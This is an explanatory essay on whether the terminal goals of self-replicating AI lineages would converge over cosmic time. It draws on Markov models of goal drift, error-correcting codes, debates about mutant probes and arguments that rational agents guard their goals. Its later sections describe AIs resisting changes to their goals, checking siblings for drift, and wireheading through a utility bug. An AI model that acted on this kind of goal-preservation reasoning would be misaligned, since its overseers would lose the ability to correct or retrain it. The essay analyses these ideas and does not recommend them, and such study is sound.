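# Whether the terminal goals of self-replicating AIs would converge in the long run

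## What would it mean for replicating AIs to converge on the same goals?

A self-replicating AI would be a machine that can build working copies of itself, both hardware and software, from materials it finds. The best-known design is the von Neumann probe, an automatic spacecraft that flies to another star, builds more spacecraft there and sends them on. If AI systems spread through the galaxy this way, copying and redesigning themselves for millions or billions of years, their goals might keep changing, become stable but differ between systems, or converge on the same ones everywhere.

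Centauri Dreams' *Future AI* (2019), an article on a website about interstellar travel, describes one such machine, a "Philosopher" probe that designs and manufactures what it needs. The article's concern is that an AI able to improve itself might change so much that it endangers its mission or, in the long run, its creators. Self-replication increases this risk because each copy could change separately.

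### Goals and lineages

An agent's terminal goals are the things it wants for their own sake, and its instrumental goals are the things it wants because they help it get something else. A probe might want iron in order to build computers, and computers in order to calculate more digits of pi. If it wants the digits for their own sake, they are its terminal goal, and it would give up the iron for a better way of getting them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that philosophers disagree about which goals are terminal. A hedonist may treat happiness as terminal, while a deontologist may put acting by a moral law above it.

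AIs with quite different terminal goals would probably share many instrumental ones. Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, getting smarter, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. These help with nearly any terminal goal. Two civilisations of probes could therefore look much alike from a distance, both taking asteroids apart and launching ships, even if one's terminal goal is to compute digits of pi and the other's is to create happy creatures. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, and it is compatible with terminal goals that differ permanently.

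Bostrom also defends the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any terminal goal. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not how goals change over time in agents that rewrite themselves, so it doesn't rule out convergence. Bostrom acknowledges that some combinations may not last, since a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

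Self-modification here means that an agent changes its own program or designs the successor that replaces it. An agent can do either without changing its goals. AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2024) distinguishes "goal stability", where a system keeps its top-level goals as everything else changes, from "moderated goal evolution", where the goals may also change within limits.

Agents that copy and rewrite themselves are hard to count. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine an assistant that spawns seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, and ask whether that makes one agent or eighteen. For the question of convergence, it is safer to group AIs by descent. A lineage is an AI system together with all the copies and redesigned successors that descend from it. Lineages nest like the branches of a tree, so if one probe's descendants fill a galaxy, they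 form one big lineage and a huge number of smaller ones, and we can compare the goals of any two branches. Bostrom suggests that for some purposes we might instead tell software agents apart by their final values, as "teleological threads", and ignore bodies and memories. But an agent whose goal changed would then count as a new thread, so no thread's goal could ever change, and we couldn't use threads to study whether goals converge.

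### Settling down and ending up alike

Stabilisation is the state in which the goals within a lineage stop changing. Convergence is the process by which the terminal goals of different lineages become nearly the same. People often use "convergence" for both. For example, Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six language models rewrite their own standing instructions and counted a run as converged when the model declared itself finished, which is stabilisation as defined here.

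In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always ends with the ball in a single slot. The comparison illustrates stabilisation well, but it also shows why stabilisation need not mean convergence, since a European wheel has thirty-seven slots and two spins usually end in different ones.

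A small Markov chain can describe the possibilities exactly. A Markov chain is a system that jumps at random among a list of states, where the chances of the next jump depend only on the present state. Here the states are three terminal goals (paperclips, digits of pi, happiness), and each step is one round of redesign. An absorbing state is one that the system never leaves.

| Outcome | Chances at each step | Absorbing goals |
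|---|---|---|
| One shared goal | Paperclips and pi each change to happiness with chance 1%; happiness never changes | 1 |
| Many fixed goals | Pi changes to paperclips with chance 1% and to happiness with chance 3%; those two never change | 2 |
| A stable mix | Paperclips change to happiness with chance 3%, happiness to paperclips with chance 1%; no lineage wants pi | 0 |
| Endless change | Paperclips always change to pi, pi to happiness, happiness to paperclips | 0 |

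In the first chain, a lineage that starts with the goal of making paperclips has a 0.99ⁿ probability of still having that goal after *n* steps, which is 37% after 100 steps and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000. Every lineage ends up with happiness as its goal, whatever goal it started with, so the goals both stabilise and converge.

In the second chain, every lineage also stops changing, but lineages settle on different goals, and more time doesn't make them converge. A lineage that starts with pi ends with paperclips a quarter of the time and with happiness three quarters of the time, because it is three times as likely to switch to happiness as to paperclips. A lineage that starts with paperclips keeps that goal.

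In the third chain, which has no absorbing goals, a lineage pursues paperclips for about 33 steps on average, then happiness for about 100, then paperclips again, and keeps alternating. In a large population, the shares settle at 25% paperclips and 75% happiness wherever they started, because only at those shares do equal numbers switch in each direction (3% of 25 is 1% of 75). The totals then hold steady while individual lineages keep switching. Two lineages picked at random agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). If the shares were 99% and 1%, they would agree 98% of the time, so a stable mix can come very close to agreement without any single lineage ever settling on a goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the related argument that a plurality of values keeps intelligence adaptive in an unpredictable world, so a superintelligence would not eliminate it. If that is right,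 variety lasts, but the proportions could still change.

If the list of goals is finite and the chances are constant, the shares always settle eventually unless some goals follow one another in a strict rotation, as in the table's last row. Without such a rotation, the shares can keep changing forever only if the chances keep shifting, perhaps because new technologies keep arriving, or if lineages keep inventing goals that none of them had before.

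The chain leaves out a lot, including fighting, trade and death among lineages. Brian Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, distinguishes drift in an individual agent's goals from shifts in how much power the agents with each goal hold. Shifts in power could make a whole galaxy uniform without any lineage changing its goals, if one lineage displaced all the others. The chain cannot be used to predict whether selection would do this, because it does not model competition.

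### Why the question needs so much time

The main reason to look so far ahead is that small yearly chances add up. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman point out in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that a society with some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state should be expected to end up in one. If that chance is one in a million per year, the probability of having entered is 63% after a million years and 99.995% after ten million. Tomasik compares this to a golf ball that rolls about at random until it drops into a hole and stays there.

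Tomasik allows that both steps of the argument can fail, since the ball may never find the hole, or something may knock it out again. Suppose the chance of settling is 1% in the first million years and halves in every million years after that. The total chance never exceeds 2%, so the ball most likely rolls forever. Or suppose the hole is shallow, and the ball has a one in a billion chance of escaping each year. It would probably stay there for a million years, but it would almost certainly escape within a trillion. So whether a goal counts as absorbing depends on the timescale, even if digital error correction can make copying extremely reliable.

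Past experience seems to suggest that goals won't settle. Tomasik thinks we should assume radical change by default, with the values of our distant descendants as far from ours as ours are from those of mammals 50 million years ago. MacAskill answers that values have kept changing partly because people die, can't fix the values of the next generation and keep encountering new technologies. He argues that these causes need not apply to AIs that don't age, can copy themselves exactly and have already invented everything worth inventing. I think these views are compatible, because Tomasik accepts that goals may eventually lock in and mainly doubts that they will be ours. Whose goals lock in doesn't matter for the question here.

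Replicating AIs would have enough time to converge. The ageing Sun will end complex life on Earth in perhaps one or two billion years, but machines could leave. According to Aeon's *Cosmic expansion is a given. Who inherits the cosmos is not*, a wave of probes that set out today would overtake galaxies at a rising rate for about 19 billion years, then more slowly until no more were within reach. Finnveden and colleagues cite a prediction that, about 150 billion years from now, the expansion of space will have put all but a few dozen of the nearest galaxies beyond travel. Lineages in separate clusters could then no longer conquer, trade with or persuade one another. Any agreement between them would have to come from what they already had in common or from reasoning that each did alone.

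### The limit of time and the limit of computation

"In the long run" can mean in the limit of time or in the limit of computation. In the limit of time, copying errors, accidents, rivals and discoveries accumulate. In the limit of computation, each agent has considered every argument and worked out what its goals imply, so it has nothing left to reconsider.

An agent can get close to either limit without approaching the other. Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution so afraid of changing its values that it stops all philosophical progress. Its values might be incoherent in ways that a little reflection could expose, but it could still keep them for as long as it lasted. Conversely, a fast enough AI might reflect more in a year than humanity has in its history, before competition between star systems had begun.

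Arguments for convergence usually concern only one limit, either time or computation. Competition needs time because it works through growth, loss and replacement. Moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, matters mainly in the limit of computation, where agents might discover those truths. Two AIs that would agree after complete reflection can still disagree forever if one of them stops reflecting early. MacAskill gives the example of religious zealots who modify themselves to be completely certain of their belief, after which no new evidence could rationally change it. Two AIs that did reach agreement through reflection could also lose it through errors.

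### Identical code, opposed wants

Two AIs with the same goal code can still have different goals if the code refers to the AI running it, so comparing programs is not a reliable test for convergence. *Anthropic decision theory* (Stuart Armstrong, 2011), a paper about how agents should decide when copies of them may exist, gives the example of two nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries. Their creeds differ despite the identical wording, because "my country" refers to a different country for each of them.

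We can write a goal as a function *u(w, i)*, which scores a state of the world *w* from the position of agent *i*. Suppose there are two exact copies of an AI with the goal "that I survive", and only enough energy to run one of them. In world *X* copy 1 runs, and in world *Y* copy 2 runs. Then *u(X, 1)* is greater than *u(Y, 1)*, but *u(X, 2)* is less than *u(Y, 2)*, so the copies rank the two worlds in opposite orders even though they share the same function. If the goal is instead to make paperclips, the score doesn't depend on *i*, and the copies rank every world alike. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) describes a similar case, in which two self-interested clones each want the same scarce resource for themselves.

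Arbel and colleagues apply the point to AI agents that control property. In one case, a thread of a future Claude model finds that it wants all threads, itself included, to help users and reduce harm. It can safely share its resources with copies. In another case, a thread finds that it wants to be the one who helps. Each of its copies would try to take the resources so that it could do the helping itself, so a prudent thread would deny them access. The second goal is as benevolent as the first, but it causes conflict because it refers to "I". Philosophers call goals of this kind indexical.

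Whether AIs with goals about "I" want the same thing depends largely on what "I" includes. Arbel and colleagues suggest that AIs inside one company-like entity might come to care about that entity, so that replacing one member would not frustrate the goal. Similarly, a probe's "I" might include its whole lineage. Copies within the lineage would then agree, but two lineages running the same code would still be rivals because each would want the galaxy for itself.

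Two lineages therefore share a goal when they would rank possible futures in the same order, and they nearly share one when they would rarely disagree about the order. AIs that run different code can also share a goal. For example, if one AI wants copy 1 to survive and copy 1 wants "me" to survive, both want the same outcome.

### Five pictures of the far future

Finnveden and colleagues set out five claims about what will happen to intelligent life:

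- A: humanity will almost certainly go extinct within a million years.
- B: under Darwinian pressure, intelligent life will spread through the stars and evolve quickly towards maximal reproductive fitness.
- C: moral reflection will reliably lead intelligent life to some particular "higher" goal, such as the happiness of all creatures.
- D: the choices of intelligent life are deeply uncertain, and it will never be possible to predict the next thousand years of them.
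- E: many features of society could hold steady for millions or trillions of years, but in many different shapes, and early events decide which.

They argue for E, and mostly argue that it is feasible. They think D is unlikely, and grant that one could reasonably argue that A, B or C is the probable outcome.

Only C implies full convergence. Its chain has one absorbing goal, which is agent-neutral, so lineages that reached it would want the same future. B may fall short of this. If selection leaves only AIs that want their own lineage to multiply, they will all run similar goal code but be enemies. Selection might not even produce AIs with that goal, since a creature can be very fit without wanting fitness. Finnveden and colleagues note that humans pursue other things that happened to go along with having descendants. Under A, there may be no goals left to compare, although human extinction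 would not settle the matter if AIs outlived us. MacAskill thinks that AIs which disempowered or killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of their own.

D is endless change. The stable mix falls between D and E, because each lineage's choices stay open while the overall shares are predictable. E is the chain with several absorbing goals, and its result depends on how many lineages settle independently. If many do, the galaxy ends up with many fixed goals. If a singleton (a world order with one decision-making agency at the top) settles first and then sends out faithful copies, the whole galaxy has one goal, but only because one winner filled it and not because any force drew different lineages together. If early events had gone differently, the galaxy would have been just as uniform around some other goal.

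E depends on the idea of lock-in, as Finnveden and colleagues define it. A feature of the future is locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. In global value lock-in, the powerful actors could have come to hold many different values before that time, but from then on they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to leave it. The probabilities are those that an extremely well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilisations run their course.

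The philosopher Toby Ord defined lock-in by whether anyone can still change things. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this approach because it requires saying which options an agent has when it was built to dislike using them. MacAskill adopts their definition because he considers rulers who could change course but never will to be a central case of lock-in. The definition also covers societies that keep changing within a narrow range, such as one with permanent cycles of boom and bust.

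Under this definition, lock-in never happens in the Markov chain with one absorbing goal, because the final goal was certain from the first step. With two absorbing goals, a lineage locks in when it gives up pi for one of them. In the stable mix, a lineage never locks in, because the odds for its distant future stay at 75 to 25. Lock-in also doesn't have to favour agreement. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of independent groups that send colonists in different directions until global coordination becomes permanently infeasible, which locks in the absence of anyone who could bring the goals back together.

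## Can copies of a goal stay identical for billions of years?

In the Markov chains above, a lineage's goal had some chance of changing at every step. The simplest cause is a copying error. Suppose radiation flips the one bit in a probe's memory that encodes the sign of its goal. A probe that wanted as many paperclips as possible now wants as few as possible. The digest Science Frontiers reported a similar worry from readers of *Physics Today* in 1982, who wrote that space radiation might alter the programs and objectives of self-reproducing probes. If such errors were common, no goal would last, and the goals of a lineage's branches would diverge at random.

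Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* compares storing goals with writing. We still have the Bible, but its writers recorded too little for us to work out what they would have thought of new technologies. An advanced civilisation could instead store a whole mind that understands the goal, and consult it about hard cases. This might take far more memory than storing a formula, but the mind would still be a string of bits.

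### Voting among copies

The simplest protection is to keep several copies and correct errors by majority vote. Suppose the mind takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and each copy of a bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping each year. Once a year for a billion years, a machine finds the majority value of each bit and writes it back to every copy.

With a single copy, each bit would flip about a thousand times in a billion years, and none of the mind would survive. With five copies, a vote goes wrong only if at least three copies of the same bit flip in the same year. There are ten ways to pick three copies out of five, so the chance is about 10 × (10⁻⁶)³, or 10⁻¹⁷. But the machine takes 8 × 10²¹ votes (8 trillion bits times a billion years), so we should still expect about 80,000 errors. Adding more copies quickly reduces that number.

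| Copies | Flips needed for a wrong vote | Expected errors in a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 24 billion |
| 5 | 3 | 80,000 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.3 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 in a million |
| 11 | 6 | 4 in a trillion |

Each extra pair of copies cuts the errors by a factor of about 300,000. This is enough even for a galaxy. If each of its 100 billion stars had eleven copies that were never compared with those at other stars, the expected number of errors across the galaxy would be about 0.4. With thirteen copies per star, it would be about one millionth.

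How often the machine refreshes its memory matters as much as how many copies it keeps. If it voted only once every thousand years, each copy of a bit would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping between votes, and there would be about 3,700 errors even with eleven copies. A probe therefore has to keep its memory powered and checked during flights that may take centuries.

### Cheaper codes

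Storing everything eleven times is wasteful. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved the noisy-channel theorem, which concerns messages sent through a channel that garbles some of them. Storage counts as such a channel because data can be corrupted between being written and being read. Every channel has a capacity, the largest share of its bits that can carry information while the rest are used for checks. Shannon showed that at any rate below capacity, codes exist that make the chance of error as small as you like, provided the message is long enough.

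If each bit flips with probability *p*, the capacity is 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). At one flip in a million, this is about 0.99998, so protecting a terabyte between two refreshes theoretically requires at least about 21 extra megabytes, while keeping eleven copies requires ten extra terabytes. Shannon's theorem doesn't show how to build such efficient codes, but Forethought notes that the best existing ones come close to the limit.

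The Golay code, an older error-correcting code, does much better than voting. The engineer Alex Ellery suggests using it in self-replicating machines and works through its arithmetic in *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022). The code stores 12 bits of data in a block of 23 and can repair up to three flipped bits. A block can have three or fewer flips in 1 + 23 + 253 + 1,771 = 2,048 ways, which is exactly the number of cases that 11 check bits can distinguish. In the terabyte example, the Golay code would leave about six damaged blocks in a billion years and use less than twice the original storage, whereas voting among five copies would leave 80,000 errors and use five times the storage.

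The processors that run a mind also make mistakes, and voting can correct these too. Several machines run each part of the computation, and their most common output becomes the input to the next part. Forethought relies on work by John von Neumann in 1952 and Nicholas Pippenger in 1990 for how much extra computation this takes. If *k* machines run each part, the chance of a wrong vote shrinks exponentially, roughly as e^(−*ck*) for some constant *c*. A computation with *w* operations then has about *w*·e^(−*ck*) errors, so *k* only has to grow like log *w* to keep this number constant. The total work is proportional to *w* log *w* instead of *w*. Going from 10²⁰ operations to 10⁴⁰ would therefore take about twice as many machines per part. The machines that count the votes can also fail, so the method requires components that are fairly reliable to begin with.

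These methods also require discrete values. A voltage that has dropped slightly still counts as a 1, and the next refresh restores it fully. A continuous quantity, such as the length of a metal rod, has no fixed set of values to which it can be restored, so small errors can add up.

### When copies fail together

The table assumes that copies fail independently. Forethought considers this fair for small hardware faults but not for something like a meteor strike, which hits every bit in a computer at once.

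Keeping copies far apart protects against most accidents of this kind. Suppose any one site has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being destroyed each year. Eleven copies in one building would probably be gone within 10,000 years. If the copies were instead at five distant sites, and the survivors rebuilt any lost site within a year, the goal would be lost only if all five sites were destroyed in the same year. The chance of that happening in a billion years is about 1 in 100 billion. Destruction is also easier to repair than a silent flip, because it is obvious which copy is missing and one good survivor can replace it without a vote.

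Keeping copies far apart doesn't protect them against a shared design flaw. Suppose a fault in the memory chips flips the same bit in every copy, with a chance of one in a quadrillion per bit per year. We should then expect 8 million errors in a billion years, however many copies there are. A lineage could guard against this by using several kinds of chip, made by different methods, which are unlikely to share the same fault. Such a flaw need not make the copies disagree, though, because if every memory in the lineage turns the same 1 into a 0, the branches still share the changed goal.

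Attackers are a harder problem because they choose where the errors go. An attacker who rewrites six of the eleven copies controls the majority vote, so the next refresh spreads the forgery to the other five. How many copies an attacker can reach depends on the balance of power between lineages, not on the error-correcting code.

### Why biology is a poor guide

Living things copy their genes much less accurately than this. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen asked how long a self-copying molecule could be before errors destroyed the information in it. Suppose a favoured sequence of *N* bases reproduces σ times as fast as its mutants, and each base copies correctly with probability *q*. The whole sequence copies correctly with probability *q^N*. It can hold its own only if σ*q^N* is greater than 1, since otherwise it loses more offspring to mutation than it gains by reproducing faster. Taking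 logarithms gives the greatest length that selection can maintain:

*N*ₘₐₓ = ln σ / (−ln *q*) ≈ ln σ / (1 − *q*)

Eigen's error threshold limits how long a sequence can be before copying errors overwhelm selection. If the favoured sequence reproduces ten times as fast as its mutants and 1% of bases are miscopied, the limit is about 230 bases. *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution* extends the formula to cases where some mutations are harmless, and finds that a plausible number of these raises the limit only a little.

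The threshold created a puzzle about the origin of life, which *Hypercycle* describes as a vicious circle. Accurate copying needs complex machinery such as proteins, but a molecule long enough to encode that machinery is too long to survive without it. Saakian, Biebricher and Hu (2011) calculate in *Lethal Mutants and Truncated Selection Together Solve a Paradox* that the length limit rises enough to solve the puzzle if many mutants die outright, along with every sequence too far from the original. The limit rises because dead mutants don't compete with the original.

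Replicating machines could use the same trick deliberately. A checksum is a short number computed from a file, and it almost always changes if the file does. If a probe can't start unless its checksum matches the original, nearly every mutation is lethal. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Merkle recommend both such a check and brittle designs that stop working after small changes. Brittleness alone may not protect a goal, since a probe with a flipped minus sign in its goal would fly and mine as well as before, so the checksum has to cover the goal too.

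Digital replicators can also stay under Eigen's limit by lowering the error rate. According to *Viruses in astrobiology*, RNA viruses make one error per 10,000 to one million bases, while eukaryotes such as animals and plants make one per 10 billion to 100 billion. Even at the lowest of these rates, copying a one-terabyte mind would introduce about 80 errors each time. With eleven-way voting, the error rate per bit is about 5 × 10⁻³⁴ per refresh. If we treat each refresh as a generation and again let σ be ten, Eigen's formula allows a length of about 5 × 10³³ bits, which is more than 10²⁰ times the length of the mind.

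Selection also can't be relied on to preserve a goal if mutant versions replicate just as fast. In that case σ is 1, ln σ is 0, and the greatest length that selection can maintain is zero. Paperclip makers and pi calculators share most of their instrumental goals, so a change from one to the other might have little effect on replication. Without error correction, a lineage's goals could decay while its mining equipment kept working. In *Quasispecies Made Simple*, Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005) explain that when viruses cross the error threshold, the favoured type is lost, which is different from the population going extinct. Probes that crossed it could keep multiplying with scrambled goals.

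### The dispute over mutant probes

Astronomers have argued about copying errors for decades, because such errors could help explain why we see no alien probes. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that any advanced civilisation would send out self-replicating probes, which would fill the galaxy quickly, so the absence of probes here suggests no such civilisations exist. Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that wise civilisations would never build them, because a mutation might remove the limits on a probe's reproduction, and its descendants could then turn all the matter in the galaxy into more probes or destroy their makers.

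In *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, Wiley (2011) argues that engineering can prevent probes from mutating as they replicate. Tipler had already proposed building restrictions so deep into each probe that a mutant would never function, and Wiley thinks a simple checksum might be enough. Wiley also points out that ordinary computer memory constantly leaks charge and keeps its data only because the computer refreshes it, yet undetected errors are very rare.

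The numbers support the reply for software. Ellery calculates that if each probe makes two more per generation, 24 generations are enough to produce 424 billion probes, more than one for every star in the galaxy. Even if all 424 billion copies were randomly corrupted, a 64-bit checksum would have only about a 1 in 40 million chance of letting any through. No probe in the first wave is more than 24 copies away from the original, so keeping a goal for a billion years after arrival is a much bigger task than spreading it.

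Wiley's comparison with cancer is weaker. A human body goes through about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, roughly 100,000 times the number of copies needed to put a probe at every star. Wiley concludes that even without good engineering, the risk of a runaway probe should be about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer. This estimate assumes that copying a probe is no riskier than dividing a cell, and it counts only the copies needed to reach every star once. If the machines at each of 100 billion stars copied themselves every thousand years for a billion years, they would make 10¹⁷ copies, ten times the number of cell divisions in a human lifetime, so over such long periods the argument has to rest on error correction.

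The biologist Axel Kowald proposed a different kind of failure in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (Kowald, 2015), in which errors build up in the hardware "without a single bit being changed" in the probe's computers. A probe with slightly inaccurate tools builds a child with worse ones, until the machines can no longer reproduce. In Kowald's toy model, each generation works 95% as well as its parent and takes longer to replicate. Reproduction stops once performance falls to 10% of the original, which happens after 45 generations. If stars are five light years apart, the probes get no further than 225 light years from home.

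Ellery replies to Kowald that error-correcting codes can make replication as accurate as we like. But this addresses mutations in the probe's instructions, whereas Kowald's probes have perfect instructions and bad tools. Freitas and Merkle had already quoted two people who distinguished the two problems. Chris Phoenix warned of "physical mutation", in which a badly built robot arm tends to build arms with the same defect. Eliezer Yudkowsky compared such defects to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold without any change in DNA.

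*The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026) proposes codes and redundancy to preserve information, and measurement, feedback and testing to keep physical parts accurate. In a simple model, a probe passes on a fraction *a* of its own deviation from the blueprint and adds a fresh error *b*. Without measurement, *a* is 1 and the deviation grows in every generation. If measurement halves the inherited deviation and *b* is 5%, the total rises towards 10% and levels off, since half of 10% plus 5% is 10%. Probes can measure against the digital blueprint, which doesn't drift, and the wavelengths of light that atoms emit, which are the same at every star.

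Kowald accepts that stable probes are possible, since living cells avoid the same kind of collapse, but argues that nobody would build them. Builders who live at most a few thousand years would want results in their own lifetimes, so they would choose probes that replicate faster and less accurately. This may be true of some biological civilisations, but it would have to be true of every one, since a single exception could fill the galaxy. The argument also doesn't fit the AIs considered here. A lineage that doesn't age and has goals for the distant future has good reason to accept slower replication in exchange for accuracy.

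Other physical problems may be harder. In Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026), a metallurgist suspects that the real limits are the ageing of materials over flights of 10,000 years or more and the difficulty of making every factory part from raw asteroid material. If so, there may be few lineages or none, but this failure to replicate gives no reason to expect the survivors' goals to change.

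A hardware defect could still change a goal. A processor that always misread one instruction would run a perfect copy of the mind incorrectly, and if the same faulty machine had made every processor in the probe, they would all make the same error and a majority vote would not catch it. Each new computer would have to solve test problems with known answers before it received the mind, and probes would need processors of more than one design. With those precautions, Wiley's conclusion holds for goals as well as for reproduction limits, at least for accidental changes.

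### Changes that copying cannot stop

In the Markov chains, error correction brings the chance of a random jump between goals close to zero, whatever goal a lineage starts with. If one lineage wants paperclips and another wants happiness, faithful copying preserves both goals. It therefore leads to many fixed goals unless all the lineages started with the same one.

Accurate copying also can't prevent changes that come from a program working properly. Forethought is confident that goals can be stored but less sure that AIs would stay motivated by them, because an AI that acts in the world has to learn, and learning may alter its values even when every bit is processed correctly. Engineers who want a replicator never to change therefore have to do more than correct errors. For a self-replicating machine on the Moon, Ellery and Eiben (*To evolve or not to evolve*, 2019) combine error-correcting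 codes with fixed neural weights, so that the machine cannot learn while it operates.

A lineage that does learn could keep a perfect record of its original mind at every star and periodically check its current goals against that record. If the goals had changed, the lineage could restore the old ones, but the changed AIs would make that decision, and they might prefer their new goals.

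## Does a rational agent have reason to keep its terminal goals?

An AI whose goals have already changed may not want to change them back, so any resistance has to come from the AI while it still has the old goals. Error-correcting codes help only if the AI wants to use them. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all advanced AIs would want to protect their utility functions. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Bostrom calls the tendency to protect one's goals "goal-content integrity".

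### The argument, premise by premise

1. An agent picks the action that it expects to serve its terminal goals best.
2. It judges by the goals it has when it chooses, even if the choice is whether to change those goals.
3. Its future self and its successors will act on whatever goals they have then.
4. A successor with different terminal goals would serve the present ones worse.

The agent will therefore choose not to change its goals and try to stop others from changing them. Sharadin explains in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments of this kind require an account of what it is to promote a goal. Here, an action promotes a goal better if it has a higher expected score, which is the average score of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

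*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a paperclip maker that considers changing its goal to making thumbtacks. Suppose it makes a million paperclips a day and could make thumbtacks ten times as fast, so that it would be much better at achieving its goal after the switch. But it would judge the switch by its current goal, and its paperclip output would fall from a million a day to zero.

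Bostrom thinks keeping its goals is even more fundamental for a software agent than survival, because software can easily switch bodies or copy itself. A probe could accept being scrapped if an equally good copy took over its work, but it should resist an upgrade that left it running with a different goal. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that replicated systems will usually still protect themselves, because each is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. The same doubt gives a probe reason to check its siblings, since a sibling that switched to making thumbtacks would also mean fewer paperclips. The argument for keeping goals therefore applies to a whole lineage as well as to a single machine.

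In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tested the argument by supposing that an AI's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Gallow found that rational choice is biased towards preserving desires, but not towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources. "Biased" means only that the AI has a better than 1/*n* chance of picking that option from *n* options. Gallow also warns that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Most of us could use a billion dollars, but few of us try to become billionaires, because of the time it takes and the chance of failure. Guarding a goal also takes time and resources, so a probe might accept a small risk of change in return for faster growth.

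### Three ways to judge a future self

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, put the argument into mathematical form. In their model, an agent chooses two things at each step: what to do in the world, and which utility function or decision rule it will use at the next step. They compare three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the goals it will have at that moment.
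- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present goals, but predicts that it will go on acting as it does now, whatever it does to its own code.
- A realistic agent scores the future by its present goals and predicts correctly that a changed self would act differently.

One example is an AI that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that sets its utility to 1 in every situation, whether it wins or loses. Suppose it would win 60% of its later games if it kept its goal and 10% if it stopped caring about winning.

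| Agent | Expected score per game if it keeps its goal | Expected score if it uses the bug | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 | 1 | Uses the bug |
| Ignorant | 0.6 | 0.6 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 0.6 | 0.1 | Keeps its goal |

The realistic agent gives an action *a* the value

*Q*(*a*) = E[*u* + *γV*]

Here E is the expected value, and *u* is the score of the next step under the present utility function. *V* is the total score of all later steps, still under the present utility function, if the agent follows the decision rule that *a* installs. The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later steps. A hedonistic agent would use the new utility function instead of the present one, and an ignorant agent would calculate *V* as if the old decision rule stayed in place.

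Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best possible decision rule, every rule it later installs will choose actions that are just as good by its original utility function. Suppose a new rule would do worse after some observation. The model gives every observation a probability above zero, so installing that rule would have a lower expected score than keeping the old one, and an agent that maximises that score wouldn't install it. The replacement must therefore be as good as the original, and the same reasoning applies to every later replacement. The agent can still rewrite itself to run faster, and it might also install a rule that would behave badly in situations it will never reach.

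The proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do. Whether an AI can know this about a successor smarter than itself is a separate technical problem. The proof also assumes that the world responds only to the agent's actions, not to the goals in its code, and that the utility function doesn't assign value to the modifications themselves.

Whatever its initial goal, a hedonistic agent, by contrast, can do no better than to adopt a utility function that gives every future the maximum score of 1. Agents that did this would rank all futures equally, so by the test used earlier they would share a goal, although an empty one. Everitt and colleagues warn that in the worst case such an agent might care only about surviving to enjoy its score. Each agent's goal would then refer to its own survival, so two of them would be rivals again. In the milder case, the agent has no reason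 to launch probes, and its lineage may never spread beyond its origin.

### The timing problem

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. The paper distinguishes means-rationality (adopting suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for reasons). Omohundro and Bostrom rely on means-rationality because they want their conclusions to hold for an AI with almost any goal. But an agent violates means-rationality only if it fails to take the means to a goal it has.

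Southan and colleagues conclude that an agent can drop a goal without ever failing to take the means to a goal it still has. Suppose a probe's goal is to make paperclips. It makes as many as it can on Monday, deletes the goal at midnight and makes none on Tuesday. It isn't failing at any goal it has on Tuesday, because it no longer wants paperclips.

One reply is that the probe makes its mistake when it decides to drop the goal. Just before midnight, it still wants there to be paperclips on Tuesday, and keeping the goal is a means to getting them. If it had blown up its factory at midnight, we would call that irrational, even though the shortfall would also come on Tuesday. Southan and colleagues respond that a goal differs from other means, because a probe that drops its goal no longer wants the paperclips it fails to make on Tuesday, as it would if it had only lost its factory.

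This response works only for certain kinds of wants. If the probe wants there to be paperclips on Tuesday, blowing up the factory and deleting the goal are equally bad, since either would leave it with no paperclips. If it wants only to avoid failing at whatever goals it has at the time, deleting a goal is as good as achieving it. If it cares only about how many paperclips exist right now, it has no preference about what it will want tomorrow.

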